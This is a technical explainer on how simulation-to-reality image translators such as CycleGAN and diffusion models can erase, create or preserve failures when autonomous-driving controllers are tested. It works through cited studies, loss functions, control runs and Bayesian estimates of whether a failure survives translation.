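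Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired simulated and real runs that use the same controller and pass criteria wherever possible. They also want researchers to report all four combinations of pass and fail, as in the first table above, and to separate routine cases from those close to the limit. To evaluate a translator, researchers would need two such tables, one comparing the real car with raw simulation and the other comparing it with simulation on translated frames. If translation helps, the second table should show fewer false alarms than the first and no more cases of false confidence. Neither small-car study can supply the second table, and the Munich experiment had no translator and no real failures.

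## How can translation erase a failure or create one?

Translation erases a failure when it removes the detail that caused it, and creates one when it adds a detail that the controller mishandles. Added detail may partly explain why the least realistic of Baresi and colleagues' three strategies exposed the most failures. Even a translated frame that passes for a good photograph of the bend can lack the shadow or show it in a different place.

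### Scenes can trade places

CycleGAN's loss can be just as low for a wrong translator as for the right one. Suppose half of the simulator frames show a shadow across the lane line, and each has an equally common counterpart that shows the same place without the shadow. Let φ be an operation that removes the shadow from frames that have it and adds it to frames that don't. Applying φ to every frame swaps the two frames in each pair, so the collection stays the same.

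Applying φ before a perfect translator G gives a new translator whose outputs still match the photographs as a collection, so the discriminator can't distinguish them from photographs. On the way back, F returns a simulator frame and applying φ again puts the shadow back where it was, so the round trip is also exact. But the new translator removes the shadow at the bend, which removes the failure, and adds a shadow to a clear stretch of road, where the controller may now fail.

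Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove the general result. If a pair of translators has zero loss, then

$$\mathcal{L}(G \circ \varphi,\ \varphi^{-1} \circ F) = 0$$

for every φ that has an inverse and leaves the distribution of images unchanged. The circle means that the operation on the right comes first. Their loss combines the cycle loss with a measure of the difference between the two distributions, which is zero when they match exactly.

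Such reshuffles are common. A simple one mirrors a bell curve about its centre. If the simulated car is 30 cm left of the lane centre as often as it is 30 cm right, a translator can mirror the car's position in every frame without penalty, and the controller will then correct in the wrong direction. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) shows that a continuous reshuffle exists under mild mathematical conditions on the distribution.

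Moriakov and colleagues tested whether a network would learn such a swap by training CycleGAN to translate a collection of handwritten digits into itself. The obvious solution is to leave every digit unchanged, but the network tended to permute them, for example turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. This generator passed each image through a narrow internal layer and had no direct connections from input to output. Many translators have such connections, which make it easier to copy the layout, and the researchers suspect that network design does more than the loss to prevent swaps. The small car is one case that supports this, since its position estimator could not have been accurate to 2.3 cm if CycleGAN had mirrored the car's position.

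The identity loss helps guard against large changes. In a second experiment, Moriakov and colleagues translated between two kinds of brain scan, then flipped every output left to right and recalculated the loss. The table also gives the PSNR (higher is better) against the true scan for one direction of translation.

| Weight of identity loss | Loss | Loss after flipping | PSNR | PSNR after flipping |
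|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, flipping the scans made the squared error about seven times as large but raised the loss by only a fifth. With the identity loss at a weight of 10, flipping made the loss five times as high. On a road, the same flip would turn a left-hand bend into a right-hand one, so the identity loss is worth including.

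It does much less to protect a shadow. The researchers prove that a reshuffle raises the full loss to no more than

$$\max(C, 1)\,\mathcal{L}(G, F) + 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\varphi(x) - x\|$$

where β is the weight of the identity loss and C limits how far the inverse of φ can magnify the difference between two images. The shadow from the earlier example changes the average pixel by 0.004. With C = 1 and β = 5, the value Zhu and colleagues' settings imply, moving it costs at most 2 × 5 × 0.004 = 0.04.

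As a stronger remedy, Shrestha and Fu propose matching several labelled subsets of the images instead of the whole collections. Suppose one set of drives averages 20 cm left of the lane centre and another averages 20 cm right. A mirror centred on either average leaves that set unchanged, but no single mirror leaves both unchanged. Their method, DIMENSION, trains a separate discriminator for each label and keeps the cycle loss.

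They prove that this recovers the correct translator if the subsets are diverse enough, which means that for any two separate regions of the space of images, at least one label makes one region more likely than the other. If the chance that a pair of labels fails this condition is at most ρ, then I labels succeed with a probability of at least

$$1 - \rho^{\,I(I-1)/2}$$

With ρ = 0.5, two labels give 50% and four give 98%, although the formula appears to treat the pairs as independent. In tests where the correct output was known, the average visual difference from it (LPIPS) fell from 0.43 with the plain CycleGAN loss to 0.29 for translating outlines into rotated photographs of shoes, and from 0.34 to 0.11 for digits and rotated digits.

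To apply this at the bend, an engineer would label every image by whether a shadow crosses the lane line. The simulator can label its own frames, and a model such as CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, could label the photographs, as it did the faces in Shrestha and Fu's tests. When a simulator frame has a shadow, its translation then has to pass as a photograph with a shadow, so the translator can no longer drop the shadow without a penalty.

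It can still move the shadow, because a label that only sorts images into two groups does not rule out reshuffling within each group. The proof also assumes that every simulator frame has exactly one correct photograph, but a plain grey road could correspond to many kinds of asphalt. Shrestha and Fu list this as a limitation. Their *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends the approach to flow matching, a relative of diffusion, instead of GANs.

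### Too many shadows, or too few

When shadows are more common in one collection than in the other, even the correct translator fails to match the two distributions. Let p be the share of simulator frames with a shadow across the line and q the share of photographs with one. If the translator keeps a fraction k of the shadows and adds shadows to a fraction a of the clear frames, an exact match requires

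$$p\,k + (1-p)\,a = q$$

If p is 50% and q is 5%, k is at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, even if the translator adds no shadows. The translator therefore has to remove the shadow from at least 90% of the frames that have one. If p is 5% and q is 50%, it has to add a shadow to at least 47% of the clear frames.

A failure search makes the first situation likely, because it keeps returning to whatever makes the controller fail. If the engineer trains the translator on frames from the search, those frames will contain far more shadows at awkward angles than ordinary dashboard photographs do. Training will then push the translator most strongly to remove the details that the search picked out.

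*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) demonstrates the effect on brain scans. The researchers trained CycleGAN to turn one type of MRI scan into another. Half of the input scans in the training set showed a tumour, and they varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then translated 300 other scans and used a separate network to classify the results as healthy or not.

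As the share of target scans with tumours rose, the classifier labelled a larger share of the translated scans as having a tumour. When no target scan had a tumour, CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans. When all of them did, it added tumours to healthy patients' scans. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so its individual labels are unreliable, but its errors alone would not produce this trend.

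Cohen and colleagues also trained translators on matching pairs. One that used only the L1 loss showed the least bias, though it failed on tumours when its training scans contained none. A paired GAN had fairly stable classifications, but its pixel errors varied with the share of tumours. These results are not fully comparable with CycleGAN's, because the paired tests also changed the share of tumours in the input scans. The researchers advise doctors against interpreting translated scans without a way to verify them, but do not object to using such scans to train other networks. An engineer who decides from one translated image of a bend whether a controller has failed is in much the same position as the doctor.

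The adversarial loss pushes the translator towards the 90%, but no translator matches the distributions exactly, so the actual figure may differ. The cycle loss pushes the other way, but removing the shadow adds only about 0.04 to it, as calculated earlier. Translators have put trees in the sky above Grand Theft Auto's streets, which shows that the adversarial loss can change driving scenes too.

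The engineer can reduce the pressure by training on ordinary simulated drives and choosing photographs with a similar share of shadows. Matching within labels, as in DIMENSION, also works, because frames with shadows are then compared only with photographs that have them. Either way, the engineer has to know which feature to balance. The shadow is the obvious candidate at the bend, but if a drain cover beside it causes the failure, the simulated frames and the photographs may still have different shares of drain covers.

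*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an extra reconstruction loss for annotated areas. Annotation is easy in a simulator, because rendering the frame with and without the shadow shows which pixels it covers. Averaging the loss over those pixels rather than the whole frame raises the penalty for a missing shadow from 0.04 to 4. However, if the loss compares the original frame with the result of the round trip, the penalty can stay low even when the translated frame has no visible shadow.

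### Patterns too faint to see

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) discovered how this happens by training CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, yet the network that turned the map back into a photograph put every dot in the right place.

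The map contained the dots as a pattern too faint to notice, which the researchers made visible by amplifying the local contrast. To measure how fragile it was, they added noise z to a generated map m and calculated how much the output of the return network R changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|R(m + z) - R(m)\|_1$$

V was almost at its maximum once the noise reached about 3/256 of the brightness range, a level invisible to the eye. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over a few pixels had little effect, so most of the hidden information must be in very fine detail.

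In another test, they pasted a tree into a field at two places and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. The changes spread well beyond the trees, but the part of each change at the tree's own position was enough to reconstruct that tree.

The cycle loss encourages this because an aerial photograph contains far more detail than a map. The same imbalance arises when a translator turns a grainy photograph into a plain simulator-style image. It can also arise in the other direction if the adversarial loss favours a road without a shadow but the cycle loss requires F to restore the shadow.

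Chu and colleagues compare CycleGAN's hidden signal to an adversarial pattern. They found that adding a faint signal to almost any map made the return network produce an aerial photograph of their choice. They did not test a driving controller, and there is no reason to expect one to be equally sensitive, because CycleGAN tunes its signal to the return network.

The risk is greater if engineers train or retrain the controller on translated frames. If the faint pattern appears wherever the simulator drew a shadow, the controller can learn to use that pattern. The controller may then swerve on a road that looks clear, and the engineers will record a failure with no visible cause.

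Compression can also make two tests of the same controller give different results. A closed-loop run passes frames straight from the translator to the controller, while a translated replay may use frames saved as JPEGs, where compression has removed the pattern. To check whether the controller is reacting to a hidden pattern, the engineer can add noise of about 3/256 to the translated frames and to ordinary photographs. If the steering changes much more on the translated frames, a hidden pattern is a plausible cause.

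Developers can also prevent the signal during training. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the simpler kind of image an extra channel, where the network can store the information openly. *RIFT Disentangled Unsupervised Image Translation via Restricted Information Flow* (2023) adds an "honesty loss" and reports that it prevents the problem. Translators that don't translate the image back, such as CUT and Richter and colleagues' method, have no cycle loss to encourage hiding information.

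### Noise removes small causes

A diffusion translator that works by partial noising, by contrast, tends to remove faint patterns. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses this as a defence. Its method, DiffPure, adds noise to an image that may contain an adversarial pattern, then runs a denoiser and gives the cleaned image to a classifier. SDEdit uses the same noising and denoising steps to translate a frame.

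They prove that adding noise makes clean and attacked images steadily harder to tell apart:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

Here p_t and q_t are the distributions of clean and attacked images after noising up to step t, and D_KL measures how much they differ. The inequality also applies without an attacker, for example to simulator frames with and without a particular crack in the asphalt.

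In one of their examples, the noise strength was 0.3 and the pattern changed each pixel by up to 16/255, or about 0.13 on the scale from −1 to 1. The noising step shrinks that change to 0.08 and adds noise of 0.78, nearly ten times as much. In principle, a denoiser could detect a faint pattern by combining thousands of pixels, as it can with a large shadow. But its training photographs contain shadows and no adversarial patterns, so it has not learned to rebuild the pattern.

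DiffPure works well as a defence. Nie and colleagues report that it classified attacked images more accurately than the best networks trained to resist attacks, by up to 5.4 percentage points on one standard image collection and 7.7 on another.

For testing, the same property means that a failure which depends on a small detail will often vanish. Suppose the controller at the bend misreads a faint speckle where the shadow meets the line. The speckle may come from the way the simulator compresses its textures, or it may be gravel that a real camera would also record. The translator can remove it in both cases, and the car then stays on the road. (Adversarial patterns also caused fewer failures on the physical small car, but there the camera and the road were real and no translator removed anything.)

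Nie and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the cleaned image can be from the original. Like the limit for SDEdit, it covers only the total change across the image, so it does not guarantee that any particular detail is preserved.

Less noise preserves more of the small details that cause failures, but *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes choosing the noise strength as still difficult, even for classifiers, where accuracy is a clear measure of success. It also describes an approach that avoids this choice by starting from pure noise and using the original image as a guide. An edge map can also protect a detail from the noise if the detail is strong enough for the edge detector to mark.

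### Unusual things become ordinary

Where noise has hidden part of a frame, the denoiser fills it in with what its training photographs make likely. An ideal denoiser would choose among possible originals x_0 for a noisy image x_t according to

$$p(x_0 \mid x_t) \propto p(x_t \mid x_0)\; p(x_0)$$

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate fits the noisy image, and the second is how common it is in the training photographs. As noise increases, the first factor distinguishes less between candidates, so the result depends more on the second.

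Suppose the lane line is missing a 40-pixel piece at the bend, where paint would be 0.2 brighter than the asphalt. The table shows the chance that an ideal denoiser keeps the gap if the added noise happens to average zero over those pixels and the surroundings offer no other clue.

| Noise strength | Gap in 5% of training photographs | Gap in 50% of training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
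| 0.3 | 30% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 57% |

At a noise strength of 0.5, a denoiser trained on well-kept roads would fill a gap in the lane line 94% of the time. If the gap caused the failure, the translated run will probably pass. Fine-tuning the denoiser on photographs of worn roads would make the gap more likely to remain, but lowering the noise strength to 0.1 would help more.

The rule also works against rare objects. The crash in *VERIFAI* happened because a network missed traffic cones in front of an orange car. Orange cars are uncommon, so a translator using strong noise might well turn the car grey, and the network would then detect the cones. Song and colleagues' survey of generative AI for testing cites a study which points out that most large image diffusion models are trained to produce standard, normal-shaped images. Another study they cite found that generated pedestrians did not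 match the specified conditions.

Recent measurements on driving scenes suggest that the average loss can be small. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) edits driving videos according to written instructions, then uses a video diffusion model to make them more realistic. This last step reduced the overlap between the lanes visible in the video and the true lanes from 52.1 to 51.0, and a score for consistent geometry across frames from 74.1 to 72.6. The researchers call the resulting hallucinations mild, which is fair for the averages. But the 1.15-point fall in lane overlap could mean that the lanes blurred slightly in every video or that about one video in 45 lost its lanes completely.

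*Zero-shot Synthetic Video Realism Enhancement via Structure-aware Denoising* (2025) reports that Cosmos-Transfer1, when restyling CARLA videos, often kept the structure of a traffic light but gave it the wrong colour. Changing a light from green to red can create a failure, and the reverse change can erase one. The researchers judged this from example images, so the finding does not show how often the error occurs. They were also presenting a competing method, which they say preserves the colour.

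*NeuralSRender* gives indirect evidence about which controls keep objects recognisable. It translated the same CARLA scenes in several ways, trained an object detector and a segmentation network on each set, and tested both on real photographs. Higher scores are better.

| Training images | Object detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw CARLA frames | 16.7 | 32.4 |
| Translated from depth only | 14.7 | 37.4 |
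| Translated from edges only | 17.1 | 35.2 |
| Translated from base colour only | 18.8 | 37.6 |
| Full *NeuralSRender* method | 19.4 | 40.8 |

Translating from depth alone improved segmentation but made detection worse than it was without translation. A depth map shows where a surface is but not what object it belongs to, so the translator may have turned some distant cars into other things of similar shape, which the simulator's labels still marked as cars. Large areas such as road and buildings would be less affected. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the researchers did not count lost objects.

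The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026). It applies the diffusion model FLUX to synthetic driving images, with a prompt not to add, remove or move any object, then adjusts the result to look more like a particular collection of real photographs. A segmentation network was more accurate on the translated images than on the originals, and an object detector did about equally well on both. If translation had removed many objects, these scores would have been lower.

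Still, the researchers attribute the better segmentation to a closer match between the translated images and what the network had learned. That gain could hide some losses. Making unusual objects look ordinary can even raise such a score, because a detector finds a normal grey car more easily than a strange orange one. High detection accuracy after translation is therefore useful to someone making training data, but a tester also has to check whether the translation preserved the car's unusual appearance.

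### When the controller helps to train the translator

General-purpose losses protect small details poorly, so an obvious alternative is to protect whatever affects the controller. Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020) did this in *RL-CycleGAN* for robot arms that learn in simulation to pick up objects. They had found that ordinary CycleGAN sometimes deleted or added objects, which makes the translated frames misleading for a robot learning to grasp.

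Their robots learn a Q-function, a network that estimates the future reward of taking a given action in the situation an image shows. The translator should not change this estimate. If q is the value for a simulator frame, q′ the value after translation and q″ the value after the return trip, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{scene} = (q - q')^2 + (q - q'')^2 + (q' - q'')^2$$

plus the same three terms for a real photograph. The translators and two Q-functions, one for each style, train together. If the translator deletes an object that the arm could pick up, the value of reaching for it drops and the loss rises.

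The researchers then trained new grasping controllers on the translated simulator frames and tested them on real robots, which made 408 attempts on unfamiliar objects for each method.

| Simulator frames used for training | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| No translation | 21% |
| Plain GAN | 29% |
| CycleGAN | 61% |
| RL-CycleGAN | 70% |

This is solid evidence that the loss preserves things that matter for grasping. But the loss preserves only what the Q-function responds to. Rao and colleagues warn that training can collapse so that the Q-function gives everything the same value, and the loss is then low however much the translator removes. They catch this by checking how well the Q-function performs. A driving network that ignored pedestrians would cause a similar problem, because the translator could delete every pedestrian without changing the steering.

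Rao and colleagues built the method for training controllers, and for that it makes sense. An engineer might be tempted to adapt it for testing by replacing the Q-function with the controller under test, c:

$$\mathcal{L}_{control} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(c(G(x)) - c(x))^2\right]$$

If this loss reaches zero, the controller gives the same command on every translated frame as on the original. In a closed-loop run, the car then follows the same path and leaves the road at the same bend. This happens whether the controller would misread a real shadow or the failure is a false alarm, so the result is not evidence for either.

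The loss can even prevent the translator from correcting a rendering defect. Suppose that without this loss, G would soften the shadow's unnaturally hard edge, and the controller would then steer correctly, changing its steering angle by 2.5°. The loss counts that change as an error of 6.25 square degrees and pushes G to alter the image until the controller steers badly again. G could restore the hard edge, or it could keep the soft edge and add a faint pattern like the ones Chu and colleagues found. If it added the pattern, the engineer would see a realistic shadow and wrongly blame the failure on it.

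Choosing between finished translators can instead erase failures. Couto and colleagues kept the translator with which their controller stayed closest to its route, which suited their aim of getting the controller to drive well in simulation. In a test for failures, the same rule tends to select translators that erase them. If each of six translators has an independent 20% chance of erasing the failure at the bend, there is a 74% chance that at least one does, and the rule will tend to pick that one.

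To avoid both problems, the engineer can choose a translator before running the controller on any of its frames, and train it with checks that don't involve the controller. The frozen label network in GANtruth is one such check, since it learned from real photographs. Another driving network could replace the controller in the loss, but if it learned from the same simulator frames, it may misread the shadow in the same way, and the translator would again learn to preserve the error.

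## How can one tell whether a particular failure survived translation?

Suppose the engineer reruns the bend with translated frames and the car leaves the road again. This may be the same failure, or the translator may have removed one fault and introduced another. To find out, the engineer has to decide what counts as the same failure, then estimate how often this translator causes failures itself.

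### Error, verdict and cause

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define several ways in which a synthetic image can match a real one. Their definitions can be adapted to compare a frame before and after translation. Let x be a simulator frame, G(x) its translation and c(x) the controller's steering command. Translation preserves the error on the frame if

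$$|c(G(x)) - c(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small tolerance. The two frames show the same view, so the correct steering angle is the same for both, and equal commands mean equal errors. If the shadow makes the network steer 2.5° too far to the right and ε is 0.5°, the error on the translated frame has to be between 2° and 3° to the right.

Cheng and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees this. If changing the image by less than r never moves the output by more than ε, then a translation that changes the image by less than r preserves the output to within ε. The guarantee is little help at the bend, where the engineer already knows that something as slight as a shadow can change the command.

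The next level is the verdict of a closed-loop run. Let V(s) be 1 if the car breaks its safety requirement in scene s with simulator frames, and 0 if it meets the requirement. Let V_G(s) be the verdict with translated frames. The verdict persists if

$$V(s) = V_G(s) = 1$$

The errors on individual frames may differ as long as both runs end in failure. Cheng and colleagues allow similar differences between single images in what they call safety-aware fidelity. A detector may find a distant car in one image and miss it in the other, but it must either find a car close ahead in both or miss it in both.

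Failure preservation in the full sense also requires the same cause. Let s⁻ be the same scene without the suspected cause, here the shadow. Then the engineer should find that

$$V(s) = V_G(s) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(s^-) = V_G(s^-) = 0$$

A controller can still fail after translation, but for a different reason. Suppose the translator erases the shadow but bends the lane line slightly to the right. The network follows the bent line, and the car leaves the road at the same bend, on the same side, perhaps even with the same 2.5° error. Running the scene without the shadow reveals that the cause has changed. The figures below are invented and assume ten runs for each entry.

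| Frames | Failures with shadow | Failures without shadow | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 10 | 0 | The shadow causes the failure |
| Translator A | 9 | 0 | The shadow still causes it |
| Translator B | 9 | 9 | Something else, such as a bent lane line, causes it |
| Translator C | 0 | 0 | The failure has disappeared |

Translator A could still mislead the engineer. If it turns the shadow's edge into a second painted line, removing the shadow also removes the false line, and the results look the same. The engineer therefore also has to compare the lane lines in the frames with the positions the simulator recorded.

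Recording how each run failed also helps. *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024) did this for drones in a plain simulator, in scenes rendered from photographs, and in real flight. Drones lost sight of their target during the approach in all three. Turns in the wrong direction after a successful approach were common only in the photographic scenes and in real flight, a difference that a count of failures alone would not have shown.

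### Comparing what the controller relies on

Removing the shadow works only if the engineer already suspects it. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, propose a more general check called decisive-feature fidelity. For each image, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of pixels that it would have to repaint to change the network's output. It repeats the search with several random seeds and averages the results into a 16 by 16 map, H(x), of the places that matter most. Applied to translation, the test is

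$$D\big(H(x),\, H(G(x))\big) \le \varepsilon_{dff}$$

where D is the average squared difference between the two maps. If the controller relies on the shadow in one frame and on a patch of grass in the other, the maps differ even when the steering angles agree.

Safaei and colleagues tested this on 2,126 pairs of KITTI photographs and frames from a virtual copy of the same drives, using a steering network and two networks that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Agreement between outputs was weakly related to the distance between maps, with correlations of −0.21, −0.09 and 0.13. They conclude that the maps contain information that the outputs do not. That is plausible, but noise in the maps would also weaken the correlations, and they acknowledge that their search for decisive pixels is noisy.

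One image pair illustrates the problem. Adjusting an image generator to make the drivable-area outputs match reduced the difference in output by 74% but increased the distance between the maps by 16%. One pair is not enough to tell how often this happens.

They set the threshold so that 90% or 95% of the calibration pairs passed. A pass therefore means that the two maps are about as similar as usual for these simulated and real images, and the usual similarity may be low. The maps show where the decisive pixels are but not what they depict. At the bend, a shadow and a false kerb in the same place could produce the same map. The experiments used fixed images, so they do not show whether matching maps lead to the same verdict when the network drives.

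### Eight possible outcomes

With simulator frames, translated frames and a real car, a test can end in eight ways.

| Simulator frames | Translated frames | Real car | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Fail | A real defect, which translation preserved if the cause is the same |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | A false alarm from something translation left alone, such as the physics, or from a new artifact |
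| Fail | Pass | Fail | Translation erased a real failure |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | A false alarm due to the rendering, which translation corrected |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Translation exposed a failure that the simulator's graphics had hidden |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Translation created a false alarm |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Both missed a real failure, perhaps because it depends on hardware or on details missing from both sets of images |
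| Pass | Pass | Pass | No sign of a defect in this scene |

These explanations are likely but not certain, because a car can fail for different reasons in each test. The engineer at the bend has usually filled in only the first two columns and must estimate the third.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) gives real counts for the first and third columns. The experiment used a small rover that steers by camera around a taped track. A search algorithm added up to ten noisy circular patches to the camera images, covering less than a tenth of each image. The researchers chose 60 of these disturbances, half of which had caused failures in simulation, and compared two simulated runs of each with one run on the real rover.

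| | Real rover failed | Real rover completed the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated run passed | 28 | 31 |

In 95% of the simulated failures, the real rover failed too. But it also failed in 47% of the cases where the simulated run had passed. Different tracks probably explain some of the failures that the simulator missed, because the simulated track was a large oval with long straights and the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. The 61 simulated failures come from only about 30 disturbances, so the 95% is less certain than it would be if each failure came from a different disturbance.

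### How much persistence is worth

The engineer wants to know how likely it is that the failure would occur in reality, given that it persisted after translation. Suppose that half of all simulated failures are real defects. Suppose also that translated runs fail again in 80% of the real cases and in 40% of the false alarms. All three figures are illustrative. For 100 simulated failures, they give

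| | Persist after translation | Disappear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 60 failures that persist, 40 are real, so persistence raises the probability from 50% to 67%. Of the 40 that disappear, ten are real, so disappearance lowers it to 25%. In symbols, with R for a real defect, R̄ for a false alarm and T for persistence after translation, this is Bayes' theorem:

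$$P(R \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(T \mid R)\,P(R) + P(T \mid \bar R)\,P(\bar R)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

If the translator often bends lane lines, 70% of the false alarms might fail again instead of 40%. Then 35 false alarms would persist alongside the 40 real defects, and a persistent failure would have only a 53% probability of being a real defect. The engineer would learn almost nothing from the translated run, even though the car left the road exactly as before.

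The starting figure of 50% matters just as much. If only 10% of simulated failures were real, a failure's surviving translation would raise its chance of being real to just 18%. If 95% were real, as for the rover, a failure that disappeared would still have an 86% chance of being real, so the engineer would be wrong to dismiss it.

Published results do not give a single starting figure. In the first Donkey Car study, by Stocco and colleagues, most simulated failures under image corruption recurred in some form, but in the later study none of DAVE-2's did. The starting figure should probably be low for a controller trained on photographs and tested on raw simulator frames, because the unfamiliar images could cause the failure on their own.

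### Control runs

The 80% and the 40% depend on the translator, the controller and the kind of scene. An engineer can estimate them most directly by translating simulated failures whose real outcome is already known. If there are too few of those, the engineer can use control runs to measure separately how often the translator creates failures and how often it erases them.

**Translating runs that passed.** If the car drove well with simulator frames but fails with translated ones, the translator has either created the failure or exposed one that the simulator hid. Suppose artifacts make half of all passing runs fail. If they affect false alarms at the same rate, half of the 60% that would otherwise have disappeared will persist, raising persistence among false alarms from 40% to 70%. Persistence among real defects would also rise, from 80% to 90%, so the probability that a persistent failure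 is a real defect would be 56%. But the extra failures would be caused by the artifacts, not by whatever caused the original failures.

The passing runs should be on roads of similar difficulty, since a slightly bent lane line may do no harm on a wide, straight road. The engineer also needs enough of them, because even if none of 20 passing runs fails after translation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Baresi and colleagues' tests of InterFuser include runs of this kind, but they were looking for new failures, and their translators also changed the weather. Using such runs to measure how often a translator itself causes failures is a proposal based on the argument here.

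The engineer can send a real photograph y on a round trip, translating it into simulator style with F and back with G. If the controller steers differently on G(F(y)) than on y, the translators caused the difference. Photographs on which the controller makes a known error are especially useful, because the share of errors that survive the round trip roughly estimates how well translation preserves real failures. The estimate will often be too low, since two translations can do more damage than one.

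Bewley and colleagues displayed round-trip images to inspect how their system interpreted the road. A study of surgical robots, *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024), comes closer to a control run. In one of its four tests, real camera images went through only the simulator-to-real translator before reaching the robot's controller, to reduce the effect of changed lighting. Because that translator had learned to leave real images unchanged, a good result there is weak evidence of how it treats simulator frames.

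Another proposal is to measure a driving controller's errors before and after translating its input images into simulator style and back. The engineer should save the simulator-style image as a JPEG before translating it back, to destroy any faint patterns that CycleGAN has hidden in it.

**Changing the seed or the translator.** If the failure appears with only one seed, the engineer should repeat the original run before concluding that the translator caused it, because the same test can pass in one simulated run and fail in another. For example, the rover experiment simulated each disturbance twice, and 61 of those runs failed. Because 61 is odd, at least one disturbance must have led to one failure and one pass.

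Lambertenghi and Stocco compared several translators on the same task using fixed images, and Baresi and colleagues did so in the control loop. Applying the comparison to one known failure would extend their work slightly.

With a diffusion translator, the engineer can start at almost no noise and increase it gradually. The failure should persist at first, because the frames have hardly changed. Suppose the controller fails on frames with a hard-edged shadow. If the failure disappears at a noise strength of 0.2, when the shadow is still in place but its edge is softer, the hard edge is a likely cause. If the failure disappears only at 0.5, when the shadow is gone too, the test doesn't show whether the shadow itself or the simulator's rendering of it caused the failure. A failure that disappears at 0.3 and returns at 0.6 suggests a translation artifact.

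Meng and colleagues varied the strength to balance realism against faithfulness. Varying it to find the cause of a driving failure is a proposal. This requires running several random seeds at each strength, because a single change of verdict could be due to chance.

**Removing the suspected cause before translating.** Fremont and colleagues switched off the plane's shadow in X-Plane, without any translation. Repeating this test with a translator gives the comparison in the table of translators A, B and C. This is probably the most useful control for bent lane lines, because it can rule out failures that persist because of an unrelated artifact. If the engineer counts only failures that depend on the shadow, most of the extra persistence due to bent lane lines disappears, and the 70% moves back towards 40%. The engineer can also add the shadow to a passing scene before translation, which should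 make the car fail there too, provided the road and the car's position are similar. The appearance swap can then show whether the controller reacts to a shadow in real camera frames.

### When several simulators agree

Another way to avoid false alarms is to keep only failures that recur in more than one simulator. Sorokin and colleagues built this into their search method, MultiSim, which tests each candidate road in two simulators. The search favours roads that differ from those already tried and on which the car strays far from the centre, by a similar distance in both simulators. A road counts as a failure only if the car goes more than 2.2 metres off-centre in both.

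To check the results, the researchers selected up to three failing roads from each group of roads with similar curvature and number of turns. They ran each selected road five times in the third simulator, which the search had not used, and called a failure valid only if all five runs failed. MultiSim averaged 70% valid failures, compared with 47% for single-simulator searches and 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results.

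However, the single-simulator failures faced a harder check because they had to recur in both of the other simulators. If each simulator independently had a 69% chance of confirming a failure, both would confirm it about 47% of the time. A failure found by one simulator might therefore be almost as likely to recur in any given new simulator as one found by two. The two checks probably aren't independent, which would put the chance of passing each one below 69%. MultiSim may still have a real advantage, but any advantage is smaller than the gap between 70% and 47%.

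How well agreement between two simulators predicted the third also depended on the controller, and an engineer could not have known in advance which pair to trust. Failures that occurred in both BeamNG and Donkey were confirmed in Udacity 99% of the time for DAVE-2 and 98% for a vision transformer, but only about a quarter of the time for TCP, a network that also receives planned positions along the road. When the search used BeamNG and Udacity instead, 80% of the failures were valid for TCP but only 55% for DAVE-2.

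None of these tests involved a real car, and the simulators have much in common. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity engine and treat the car as a rigid body. The researchers gave all three simulators similar scenes, with asphalt, green grass and sunny weather. They had also trained the controllers on images from all three, so no controller was tested on images unlike its training data, as a network trained on photographs would be in a simulator. If all three simulators draw shadow edges too sharply, a controller can fail in all of them and still drive well on a real road.

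The same applies to translators. In the illustrative example, one translated failure raises the probability of a real defect to 67%. A failure that persists with a second translator raises it to 80% if the two translators' errors are independent, but leaves it at 67% if the second always gives the same result as the first. With two diffusion translators built on the same pretrained model, the probability is likely to be in between, because both learned from the same photographs and may remove the same unusual details. A CycleGAN trained to copy one of them adds even less evidence. It is better to combine methods with different weaknesses, such as a diffusion translator and a reconstruction from photographs.

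### Recreating rendered scenes in a real car

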